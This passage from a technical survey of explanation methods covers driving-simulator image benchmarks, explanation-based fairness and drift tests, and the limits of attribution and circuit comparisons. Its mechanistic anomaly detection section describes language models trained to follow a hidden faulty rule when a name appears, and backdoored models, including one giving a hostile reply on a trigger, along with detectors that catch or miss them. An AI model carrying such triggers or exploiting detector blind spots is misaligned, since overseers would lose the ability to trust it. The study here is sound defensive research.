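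The control also gives a rough scale for judging the benchmark distances. For steering, the average DFF between real images and those from the generator with no extra training goal was 0.00024, about the same as the DFF between the original network and the copy that still used the road. The worst generator averaged 0.00036. Distances of this size can apparently arise without a switch to a new cue, but the comparison is loose because the control compares two networks on the same image, while the benchmark compares one network's treatment of two images.

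The main limitation of the control is that it compared models, while C-DFF and DFF are for comparing inputs. An earlier attempt to plant a shortcut in the simulated images produced no significant response. The team attributes this to the simplified, gradient-based search it used, a plausible but untested explanation. The control also worked only for steering, and a similar construction failed for the two YOLOP heads. Finally, the patch sat away from the road, where new evidence is easy to see. A misleading cue on the road surface might be harder to detect.

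In a simpler test, the team added a mark to the simulated images, and DFF rose steadily for all three outputs as the mark was made stronger. Almost any change to an image changes the evidence map, so this shows only that DFF has some sensitivity to changes in the image.

### Checks on the evidence maps

A map that reflects what a network has learned should change when random weights replace the trained ones. The weight-randomisation check makes this replacement layer by layer, from the output backwards, and compares each new map with the original. For steering, the rank correlation between the two fell from 1 to a low of 0.44 partway through, and was 0.56 once all the weights were random. The map therefore depends on the trained weights, but much of its pattern survives without them and must come from the image and the architecture. A real scene and its simulated copy share the same layout,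 so this surviving pattern makes their maps overstate how similarly the network treats them. For the YOLOP heads, the randomised maps were nearly constant, and a rank correlation with a constant map is undefined.

DFF also mixes two kinds of change. The evidence may move to another part of the image, or the whole map may become stronger or weaker, which can mean only that the output is easier or harder to change. To isolate relocation, the team scaled each map to the same total and measured the distance again. Across the three systems, DFF's rank correlation with this relocation distance ranged from 0.13 to 0.86, and its rank correlation with the change in total ranged from 0.50 to 0.75. DFF mostly measured changes in strength for the drivable area and relocation for the other two systems. Mixing the two kinds of change does not explain DFF's weak relation with outputs, because scaling the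 maps changed those correlations by less than 0.05. Using grids from 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 changed them by at most 0.04.

In the most damaging check, the team found the evidence using the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel instead of the counterfactual search, and recomputed the distances for the 60 pairs from other scenes. The two sets of distances agreed well only for the drivable area, where the rank correlation was the 0.87 mentioned earlier. The correlation was 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines, so a pair that is a close match by one method may well be a poor match by the other. Both methods found a weak relation between distance and output agreement, but unreliable distances would also produce a weak relation.

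Steering has the planted-cue control, but its distances depend heavily on the method. For the drivable area, two methods agree on the distances, but these mostly measure the strength of the evidence, and no control confirms them. Lane lines have neither the control nor agreement between methods. Safaei and colleagues therefore recommend DFF and C-DFF for screening large sets of images, not for ranking individual generators. A person then reviews each flagged pair. One map takes about a second on a single graphics processor, and the whole benchmark took about 50 minutes.

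### Training generators on the measure

If DFF measures a fault in simulated images, a generator might learn to correct it. In a promising first attempt in 2025, Safaei and colleagues trained a small network to adjust a generator's settings, such as contrast and how closely the picture follows the layout. They trained it to improve the match with the real image and the match in output, and to lower DFF. On 425 test images, DFF fell by an average of 0.064 for steering, 0.025 for the drivable area and 0.008 for lane lines. The last two improvements are slight, given that a tenth of the pairs used to set the thresholds had distances above 0.57.

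Matching outputs may not be enough. For one pair in that study, training for output agreement alone cut the error in the drivable area by 74% but raised DFF by 16%. Adding DFF to the training goal cut the error by the same amount and limited the rise in DFF to 7%. For lane lines, training on outputs alone did slightly better on DFF than training on DFF itself, so adding DFF does not always help.

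The November benchmark did not reproduce the success. This time the team retrained the ControlNets themselves, and none of the nine generators with an extra goal had significantly lower DFF or C-DFF than the one without. With 96 pairs, the test could have missed a small benefit. The training also used a shortened version of the counterfactual search, which may have given the generators a poor training signal. The two studies differed in both the training method and the test images, so the team could not tell which was responsible for the different results.

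The three generators trained for steering produced visibly broken images, and all 36 of their pictures examined in a separate check counted as failures. Their structural similarity to the target images, which is 1 for identical pictures, averaged about 0.25, compared with 0.59 for the generator with no extra goal. Yet one of the three had the lowest average C-DFF for lane lines of all ten generators, so an engineer who chose a simulator by that number alone would have picked one that failed.

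## Comparing groups of inputs and detecting unusual ones

The reference for a comparison can also be a whole set of inputs. Fairness researchers compare the scores of one social group with those of another, engineers compare new data with training data, and safety researchers compare single inputs with trusted examples. The studies in this section score table columns (such as income or education), image regions, or model components rather than concepts. Most of their methods would work equally well with concept scores, since they only need a list of numbers for each input.

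### Equal treatment

Fairness audits usually compare outcomes. The best-known criterion, demographic parity, requires a model's predictions to be statistically independent of group membership, so that a lender, for example, approves men and women at the same rate. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, argue that equal outcomes can hide unequal treatment. Under their criterion, equal treatment, the explanations of the predictions must also be independent of group membership:

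- demographic parity: f(X) ⊥ Z
- equal treatment: S(f, X) ⊥ Z

X is a person's features, Z is their group and f(X) is the model's prediction. S(f, X) lists the Shapley values of the features, with the model's average prediction as the baseline, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two features, f = x₁ + x₂, and two groups of equal size. In the first group, x₁ follows a bell curve centred on 2, and x₂ is spread evenly between −3 and −1. In the second group, the features swap roles. The sum has the same distribution in both groups, so the model satisfies demographic parity. But x₁ raises the prediction by an average of 2 in the first group and lowers it by an average of 2 in the second, so the explanations differ. These figures use the average over everyone as the baseline. Mougan and colleagues subtract each group's own average, so only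 the shapes of the distributions differ, but they reach the same conclusion.

Equal treatment guarantees demographic parity. The Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so if the whole list of values is independent of the group, the prediction is too.

Checking each feature separately can miss differences in how a model treats two groups. Suppose that f = x₁ − x₂, that each feature is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and that a person belongs to group A if the two features match. Each feature's contribution, taken alone, is independent of the group, but the prediction is 0 for everyone in group A and nonzero for everyone else. Checking only the protected attribute's score can also miss differences, because the model may use a feature correlated with that attribute.

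The team therefore tests the whole list at once with a second classifier, the inspector:

1. Train the model on a third of the data.
2. Compute the Shapley values for another third, and train the inspector to predict each person's group from them.
3. Measure the inspector's AUC on the remaining third.

If the explanations are independent of the group, every inspector has an expected AUC of 0.5, so an AUC significantly above 0.5 is evidence of unequal treatment. An AUC near 0.5 is less conclusive because the inspector may be too weak to detect a difference. In one comparison across five types of model, decision-tree inspectors scored between 0.63 and 0.66, while logistic-regression inspectors scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

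Mougan and colleagues applied the test to models trained on US census data, comparing pairs of racial groups as defined in the data. The table shows some of the results, along with the AUC of an inspector given only the predictions.

| Prediction task | Groups | AUC from explanations | AUC from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian, Other | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Same address a year ago | Asian, Mixed | 0.75 | 0.51 |
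| Employment | Other, Black | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Long commute | Asian, Black | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Long commute | White, Mixed | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Explanations gave a higher AUC than predictions in all 36 comparisons. This is expected, since an inspector can recover the prediction by adding up the Shapley values. The 16 comparisons in which the predictions barely revealed the group, with an AUC below 0.55, are more informative. In these, the explanations gave AUCs between 0.56 and 0.75. When the team assigned people to groups at random, the AUC was 0.50. For income, education was a major source of the differences between groups, while hours worked mattered less.

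### Do different explanations mean unfair treatment?

In the two-feature example, the model applies the same formula to everyone, and the explanations differ only because people's feature values differ. With a weighted sum, each feature contributes its weight times its distance from the average, so the explanations will differ whenever the groups differ in a feature the model uses.

The test ignores group differences in features that the model doesn't use. In artificial data where one feature differed between groups but did not affect the outcome, an inspector given the raw features detected a difference, and one given the explanations did not. But the test does not show whether a feature that the model does use is a legitimate basis for the decision. Suppose a lender considers only income and debt, and one group has higher incomes on average. The lender would fail the test, even though any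 two people with the same income and debt get the same score for the same reasons.

Mougan and colleagues criticise demographic parity on similar grounds. They argue that if one group has better prospects, a model may have to favour individuals from the other group to equalise outcomes. But they also prove that their own criterion, equal treatment, requires demographic parity, so the criticism applies to it too. Ferrara, one of the co-authors, accepts in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) that a legitimate feature such as education can explain a disparity, and offers a separate test for rankings that takes such features into account. He also writes that a better-than-chance result from an inspector proves that the model treats groups differently. This is true only if "treatment" includes the effect of people's own circumstances.

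One answer to the objection is to compare only people who are alike in the ways that matter. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of the field, write this condition as

P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = b)

where E(X) is the explanation, X_rel the features relevant to the task, and A the group. In their example, a model approves two loan applicants who differ only in their group, but counts debt more heavily against one and gives the other more credit for income. Differences in finances cannot excuse this, because there are none. Popoola and Sheppard add that explanations computed after training cannot certify a model as fair, since explanation fairness also depends on causal assumptions that observed data cannot settle.

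In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) apply this idea by matching people from one group with the most similar people from the other, then comparing the two sets of explanations. A result close to 1 means that the explanations are alike (*Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, 2025). The lender who considers only income and debt would pass if the matches were close.

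But matching can also hide unfair treatment. If a model uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity, two people who match on every feature, including postcode, will get the same explanation, so the matched test will detect no difference, though the unmatched test would. Neither test can determine whether postcode is a relevant feature, so a person has to decide.

*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) uses people's correct labels instead. For each prediction, it computes the contributions several times, each time using the typical features of a different group as the baseline, calculated only from people with the same label. It then measures how much the results vary. This makes sense if the labels are sound, but labels based on past hiring decisions, for instance, may contain the bias the audit is meant to detect.

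### Eye screening across ethnic groups

In medicine, disease severity is an obvious feature to hold constant. In *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, Djoumessi and Berens (2026) held it constant when studying a network that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. They used 90,595 photographs, each graded from 0 (healthy) to 4, and trained the network to separate grade 0 from the rest. They then compared the five largest ethnic groups in the data.

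The scores in this study belong to image regions. For each photograph, Djoumessi and Berens computed a 16 × 16 map of the areas that supported the prediction and scaled it to add up to 1. They averaged the maps within each group and compared the averages using the Explanation Consistency Score:

ECS = 1 − JS(p, q)

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Here p and q are the two average maps and m is their average. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps that do not overlap, so an ECS of 1 means perfect agreement.

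The mix of severity grades varies between groups. About 45% of the photographs of patients of Indian origin showed the disease, compared with 17% for Asian patients. Among the diseased eyes, 61% were grade 2 in the Indian-origin group and 47% in the Latin American group. If the lesions of grades 1 and 2 tend to look different or appear in different places, the average maps will differ between groups even if the network treats each grade the same way in every group. Djoumessi and Berens therefore also compared the groups' maps within each of these two grades.

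The table shows each group's average ECS with the other four, based on maps made with Score-CAM. Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that the network detected.

| Group | Sensitivity | ECS, all grades | ECS, grade 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian origin | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Asian | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| African descent | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Latin American | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Caucasian | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

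Sensitivity varied by 23 percentage points between groups, but the overall ECS varied by only 0.03. For grade 2, the ECS ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. Djoumessi and Berens conclude that the network relied on broadly similar visual evidence in all five groups, and that groups can differ in performance without differing in explanation. A second method of making the maps gave slightly lower scores but a similar pattern.

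The scores are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they appear, because the ECS can exceed 0.9 even when the network treats two groups quite differently. For example, if there were two regions and the network drew 80% of its evidence from the first for one group but 50% for another, the ECS would be 0.93. Comparing random halves of a single group would give a better idea of what counts as a high score. Noise may also explain part of the low grade 1 score for Asian patients. The dataset has only 321 such photographs, so the test set contained about 48, and the team used only those that the network classified correctly.

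Leaving out the errors is also a problem for the main conclusion, because the groups differed mostly in how often the network missed the disease, and the maps of the missed cases are most likely to show why. Finally, an average map records only where the evidence was, so it could look the same for two groups even if the network used lesions in one and something else nearby in the other.

### Monitoring new data

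The inspector can also compare new data with the training data. *Explanation Shift* (2023) gives an example in which the model again adds two features. In training, the first feature lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. The new data swaps these ranges. The predictions have the same distribution as before, but the first feature now contributes 1 more on average and the second 1 less.

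*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) combines this test and equal treatment in a single framework. It is meant for the period just after a model goes into use, when accuracy can't be measured because the right answers aren't yet known. In the experiments, using explanations was more sensitive to changes in a model's behaviour than other ways of detecting shifts in the data. However, the framework's result applies to a whole batch of inputs and does not by itself identify the unusual ones.

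### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection tests each input separately to see whether a model produced its output by the same process as on a set of trusted examples, without requiring anyone to understand that process. PCX similarly compares a picture with the prototypes of its class, but mechanistic anomaly detection uses the trusted examples to define what is normal.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models trained to answer correctly when a question contained the name "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". In one version of the task, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so that 12 + 14 makes 36. The detectors learned from the Alice examples alone and then had to pick out the Bob examples.

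In earlier experiments, a detector could succeed just by noticing an unfamiliar name. The team therefore used 16 names in place of Alice and 16 in place of Bob. The trusted examples contained four of the Alice-like names and came from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test examples contained twelve other names of each kind and came from the hardest quarter. Detection became harder on most tasks with more names.

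The team compared plain activations, which show the model's internal state, with attribution features, which estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the output of one attention head were replaced by its average. Attribution features are therefore approximate removal scores for attention heads, the components that carry information between words. The team measured how unusual each example was by its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted examples or by its local outlier factor, which is high when the area around a point is much emptier than the areas around its nearest neighbours. The table gives the average AUC over all tasks.

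| Features | Measure | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 0.64 |

Attribution features did about as well as activations on Mistral and worse on Llama. In PCX, by contrast, relevance scores separated image classes much better than activations did. One possible reason is that a single number per attention head is a coarse description of what the model is doing.

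Attribution features provided some independent information. Across tasks and layers, the results of different activation detectors were almost perfectly correlated (0.97 to 0.99), but the correlation between an activation detector and an attribution detector was only 0.60. Attribution did modestly better in several cases where activations did no better than chance. But simply combining the two kinds of features did not improve the results.

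Detection was almost as good when Alice and Bob would have given the same answer as when they would have disagreed. For Mistral, attribution with the local outlier factor had an AUC of 0.84 in both cases. The detectors therefore did not rely only on wrong answers, but they may have been responding to the model's internal representation of which kind of name it had read rather than to its use of the faulty rule.

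On arithmetic, the best detectors were almost perfect for both models. On the other tasks, the average AUC for Llama was between 0.42 and 0.53, about what guessing would give. In three of these tasks, Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so for questions about city populations and sentiment, but detection was still poor. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake but are too inconsistent for more serious uses.

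### Influence functions

A newer method compares inputs by the parameters they depend on, without using activations or scores for individual features. It is based on influence functions, an older tool for estimating how a training example affects a model.

Training adjusts the parameters w to minimise the total loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on the training examples. If an example z receives a little extra weight, the best parameters move slightly, and any quantity φ that depends on them changes too. The rate of change is

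influence(z, φ) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the parameters, and ∇φ is the gradient of φ. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that shows how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. Where the loss curves sharply, the parameters move less.

Suppose a model has two parameters and H is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. Giving more weight to a training example with the gradient (2, 0) moves the parameters at a rate of −(2/4, 0/1), or (−0.5, 0). If a second input's loss also has the gradient (2, 0), that loss changes at a rate of 2 × (−0.5) = −1, so it falls. If a third input's loss has the gradient (0, 2), it doesn't change because it depends only on the other parameter. Influence therefore shows whether two inputs depend on the same parameters.

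For large networks, H is enormous and usually has no inverse. A Bayesian version of the method avoids it by making many copies of the model, each with slightly different parameters, and recording the loss on every input in every copy. When the parameters change by Δw, the loss on z changes by about ∇ℓ(z) · Δw, so the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(z′)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the parameter changes. Apart from the sign, this is the influence formula with Σ in place of H⁻¹. The copies are sampled so that Σ is close to the inverse of a slightly adjusted Hessian.

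Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, used this to detect unusual inputs. They compare each new input with trusted examples instead of training examples, and compute its loss as if the model's own answer were correct, because the right answer is unknown. They use correlation instead of covariance because the losses of unusual inputs tend to vary more. For example, if a trusted picture has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 in four copies of the model, a new picture with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with it, and one with losses of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 has a correlation of 0. A low average correlation with the trusted examples suggests that the model used a different process for the new input.

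Most of the tests involved backdoors, which are responses that someone has trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. Each defence received a rating that combines its success against the backdoor with accuracy on normal images, where a perfect defence scores 1 and no defence scores 0.5. Across 25 combinations of image dataset and backdoor, the best version of the method that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the detection threshold that gave the best rating, for its own method and the rival detectors alike. When only 0.1% of the training pictures contained the trigger, the method's advantage was smaller, with a rating of 0.63 against 0.59.

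The advantage was larger for a language model that gave a fixed, hostile reply whenever a short biography described the user as a software engineer. The new method had an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best of four activation-based detectors.

The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly, but this does not show that it is better than the detectors in the 2025 study. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a single arithmetic task with equally difficult trusted and test questions, and their method analysed all the test examples together. Some of the earlier detectors were also perfect on arithmetic. On a standard test with unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, the method's AUC was 0.87, slightly below the 0.91 of a simple nearest-neighbour method.

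Making and running so many copies is slow. With a small language model, the method took about 12 seconds per input, compared with 0.1 seconds for detectors based on activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using it as a second check on inputs that a faster detector has flagged. The method needs few trusted examples, and 50 were enough for an AUC of 0.99 in one image test. However, the analyst has to trust how the model reached its answers on those examples, as well as the answers themselves. If the model used the same shortcut on all of them, such as the source tag on the horse pictures, the method would treat that shortcut as normal. The correlation also doesn't show which concept or feature was responsible, so an analyst would still need influence scores to explain why an input was unusual.

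## When similar scores show that inputs were treated alike

Researchers usually compare score vectors to find out whether a network treated two inputs alike. "Alike" can mean at least four things:

- The two outputs are the same, or nearly so.
- The same concepts get the credit for both outputs.
- The network carries out the same computation on both inputs, from the pixels to the logits.
- Both outputs change in the same way when someone makes the same change inside the network, such as removing a concept.

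A close match between two vectors of contribution scores shows that the same concepts contribute by similar amounts, at least as measured with the chosen layer, method and baseline. If the scores add up to the logit and have not been rescaled, the two logits must also be close, although comparing the logits directly is easier.

Two inputs can have the same score for a concept even if their outputs would respond differently to an intervention on it. Suppose that a logit depends on a single concept with activation u and equals 4 − |u − 4|, so it rises until u reaches 4 and then falls. The logit is 2 both when u is 2 and when u is 6. With a baseline of u = 0, any method whose scores add up to the change in output gives the concept a score of 2 in both cases. Removing the concept lowers both logits by 2, but making it slightly stronger raises the logit when u is 2 and lowers it when u is 6.

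*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general version of this for methods that are linear in the model and whose scores add up to the output, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. If the range of possible models is wide enough, one cannot tell from a feature's score alone whether the output rises or falls with that feature near the input. A researcher who also has the network can strengthen the concept and see how the output changes.

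Scores from one layer also can't show that the whole computation was the same, because they describe only the steps after the cut.

### What the inference assumes

Similar scores show that a network relied on the same evidence only if the scores are faithful, the concept basis captures what the network uses, the layer is suitable, and the distance measure preserves the differences that matter.

Unfaithful scores can easily match if they depend mainly on the image and hardly on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) applied the weight-randomisation check described earlier to heatmap methods and found that some methods that produced convincing heatmaps were insensitive to the model.

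Later studies questioned how much this check proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the task. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original check, passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) showed that heatmaps of pure noise easily score well, because they change whenever anything changes. Passing is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, and a failure may be partly due to the task.

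Another approach is to build a model whose scores are exact. Steerling-8B, the language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, has a layer of concepts just before its output, and each logit is exactly the sum of their contributions. A separate channel carries whatever the named concepts leave out. The scores are exact for this last step, but two inputs could still activate the same concept for different reasons.

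A basis can omit something the network uses, as when the concepts for a flamingo left out red. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili offer a partial check for a concept an analyst may leave out. If their retrained copy of the later layers cannot detect the concept, they conclude that the network has "forgotten" it by that point and that it can't affect the output from there on. For instance, a network that predicts people's jobs from photographs might discard the colour of their shoes after a few layers. But the copy could also fail because it had too few examples to learn from, and success shows only that the concept is present.

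The choice of distance measure and threshold alone can determine whether inputs count as treated alike. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) compared the parts of a language model that were active in 64 kinds of arithmetic problem. All 64 belonged to one family at a similarity threshold of 0.4, but they formed about five families at 0.6, including one for problems whose two numbers have the same number of digits. No two kinds of problem gave identical results, so whether the model solves them all in the same way depends on the threshold.

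### A false match

Suppose that one picture shows a zebra and another shows a plain horse under a striped watermark. An early layer has separate concepts for striped texture and for the watermark. A later layer has a single "stripes" concept, whose activation is the sum of those two concepts' activations, and the zebra logit is 2 × stripes.

| | Zebra | Horse with watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in the early layer (texture, watermark) | 4, 0 | 0, 4 |
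| Activation of "stripes" in the later layer | 4 | 4 |
| Zebra logit | 8 | 8 |
| Contributions in the early layer | 8, 0 | 0, 8 |
| Contribution of "stripes" in the later layer | 8 | 8 |

The scores are identical in the later layer, but their cosine similarity in the early layer is 0. The later-layer scores are exact and account for the whole logit, and any reasonable distance between them is zero, so the only problem is the choice of layer.

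Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a real channel with this problem in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. It contributes to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower". For each class, the team used gradient times activation to compute how much each channel in the previous layer contributed to this channel. The average vectors for the two classes had a cosine similarity of 0.47, just under the team's chosen minimum of 0.5 for a channel with a single meaning.

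The limit is arbitrary, but the next step gives better evidence. The team split each such channel in two, fed each half mainly from the earlier channels that mattered for one class, and added a correction to keep the network's output the same. On average, the two halves had 114% and 125% of the original activation for their own concept, and −9% and −21% for the other. The two concepts therefore reached the channel by largely separate routes. A clock and a cauliflower could get the same score for this channel although they have nothing visible in common.

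### Scoring several layers

The obvious remedy is to score the previous layer as well. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) do this for individual pictures in *PURE*. They take the 100 pictures that activate a neuron most strongly, compute how much each neuron in the previous layer contributes to that activation, and group pictures with similar contributions. One neuron's pictures separated into lipsticks and boars. A new picture is assigned to the nearest group, so a researcher can check whether two pictures that activate the same neuron do so through similar contributions from the previous layer. When visual similarity was measured with CLIP, these groups were more coherent than groups based on activations. The team did not test the groups with people.

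Adding layers makes false matches less likely, but it also turns up more differences that don't matter. For example, any two photographs differ at the level of pixels. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect from grouping prompts by the parts of a language model they used. Prompts with different wording tended to separate more clearly when the parts were defined more finely, even though the task was the same throughout.

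Anyone claiming that two inputs were "treated alike" therefore needs to specify at what level. The difference between texture and watermark matters because a new picture may have one without the other, but a difference between the concepts for left-facing and right-facing zebras usually doesn't matter, even if it is just as large.

Even a genuine match can reveal a fault in the network. The blurred scene resembled the "Windsor tie" prototype because the network relied on blur in both.

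### A false mismatch

Scores can also differ when the evidence is nearly the same. Suppose a logit equals the larger of two activations, a and b, and two inputs have activations (2, 1.9) and (1.9, 2), so both logits are 2.

| Method | First input | Second input | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 |
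| Shapley values, zero baseline | (1.05, 0.95) | (0.95, 1.05) | 0.995 |

The gradient gives a nonzero score only to the larger activation. Integrated gradients has the same problem here, because a stays larger than b along the whole path from zero to the first input. Shapley values average over both orders of adding the activations. For the first input, adding a raises the logit by 2 if a comes first and by only 0.1 if it comes after b, so a averages 1.05. The increases for b are 1.9 and 0, which average 0.95.

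The gradient is correct for small changes, since a tiny increase in a raises the first logit and leaves the second unchanged. But the mismatch in scores is misleading about what evidence the network had for its output, because in both inputs either concept would have been almost enough. Kiourti and colleagues would blame the scoring method, since the inputs and the logits are both close but the scores are far apart.

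Scoring a and b as a group would remove the problem, since the pair contributes 2 to both logits. More generally, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, scores for single features fail even for very simple functions, while scores for groups of features can succeed. However, grouping texture with the watermark in the zebra example would bring back the false match, so a researcher has to know which concepts are interchangeable for the purpose before grouping them.

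### Many circuits for one mechanism

False mismatches also occur on a large scale. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits, small sets of components and connections that can reproduce most of a network's behaviour on a task. The task was to copy a word that had followed the same sequence of words earlier in a text. They divided the words into four bands, from rare to very common in the training data, and used an automated search to look for a circuit in each band for five language models.

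The circuits for rare and common words differed considerably, which researchers often take as a sign of separate mechanisms. But connections that the search found in only one band helped almost as much in the others, where they improved accuracy by 81% to 97% as much as in their own band. Swapping internal activations between bands also indicated that they were interchangeable.

Much of the difference came from the search itself. When the team repeated it with new words from the same band, only 21–27% of the connections in the largest model appeared in all three runs. The circuits still worked about equally well on each other's words. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also reports that replacing the example pictures of a concept with equivalent ones can change a circuit substantially.

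A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have found a real difference. To check this, the team trained small networks on a task with two different rules and confirmed, by removing components, that six of the networks used different parts for each rule. The same tests found the difference in those six. In the main experiment, the tests could still have missed an advantage of less than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, and the team did not test for differences inside a component.

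Other evidence shows that a model can treat inputs from the same task differently. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as the same kind of question with different wording. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. For example, when a model had to recall one of several listed objects, the circuit for the first object reproduced 93% of the model's behaviour on questions about that object, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

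Overlap between circuits predicted these results poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, while the 7 pairs that transferred neither way had a lower median of 0.45. The circuits for the first and the eighth object shared more of their connections (0.41) than the interchangeable circuits for rare and common words in Bayat Makou's largest model (0.37). The two studies used different models and search methods, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that no fixed level of overlap separates the same mechanism from a different one. Both teams had to test each circuit on the other inputs to tell whether the mechanism was the same.

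### Removing a concept from both inputs

The same approach works for concepts. A researcher can remove a concept from both inputs and compare how the outputs change, as well as comparing the scores.

In the zebra example, removing the later "stripes" concept lowers both logits by 8, which repeats the false match. Removing the watermark concept from the early layer lowers the horse's logit by 8 and leaves the zebra's unchanged, which reveals the difference. In the larger-of-two example, removing *a* lowers the first logit from 2 to 1.9 and leaves the second at 2. The inputs respond almost alike, as they should, but their removal scores are (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. Comparing the sizes of the changes therefore works better here than comparing their directions.

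Removing one concept may change nothing if another can replace it, as with the stripes and mane earlier, and removing two may also change nothing. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili give the example of a diagnosis that requires either symptoms A and B or symptoms C and D. If a patient has all four, removing A and B doesn't change the diagnosis, but removing A and C does.

A concept's influence score also depends on the value that replaces the concept. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other questions also had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values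 for every capital, and the model needed that constant signal to answer at all.

Setting these neurons to zero would therefore affect the model's output on two questions in similar ways, whatever information the model used about the cities themselves. A researcher who wants to know whether two inputs share specific evidence can learn more by replacing a concept's activation with a typical value than by removing it.

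### Exchanging a concept between inputs

The most direct test replaces an internal value from one input with the corresponding value from the other. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls this an interchange intervention, and many researchers call it activation patching. In an example from the software library *pyvene* (2024), a language model processes "The capital of Spain is" while three of its internal values come from "The capital of Italy is". The researcher then looks at how the output changes.

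For two pictures, the procedure is:

1. Run both pictures through the network and record the concept's activation in each.
2. Run the first picture again, but with the second picture's activation for that concept.
3. Do the reverse for the second picture.
4. Compare the new outputs with the original ones.

If the outputs stay the same, the two values are interchangeable in those contexts, though the reason may be trivial. In the zebra example, exchanging the later "stripes" activation changes nothing because it is 4 in both pictures. But exchanging the watermark activation in the early layer raises the zebra's logit from 8 to 16 and lowers the horse's from 8 to 0. The choice of layer therefore matters as much for an exchange test as it does for the scores.

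If the outputs do change, the cause may be disruption, since the network has to work with a mixture of two inputs that never occurred together. In another of Yavuz's experiments, inserting values from an unrelated question typically removed 85% to 92% of the model's preference for the right answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) controls for this well by exchanging activations between answers that a model had given with high and with low confidence, and between answers with the same level of confidence. The same 400 answers received activations from both sources, so the difference between the two results separates the effect of confidence from the effect of any foreign activation.

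An exchange can also create an effect that the network does not normally produce. Suppose a layer has two neurons, p and q, and the logit equals q, so p has no effect on it. One input has the activations (0, 1) and the other (4, 1), so both logits are 1. A researcher who believes that the direction (1, 1) represents a concept exchanges only the part of the activations that lies along it. This changes the first input's activations from (0, 1) to (2, 3) and its logit from 1 to 3. Exchanging the full activations of both neurons would have left the logit at 1.

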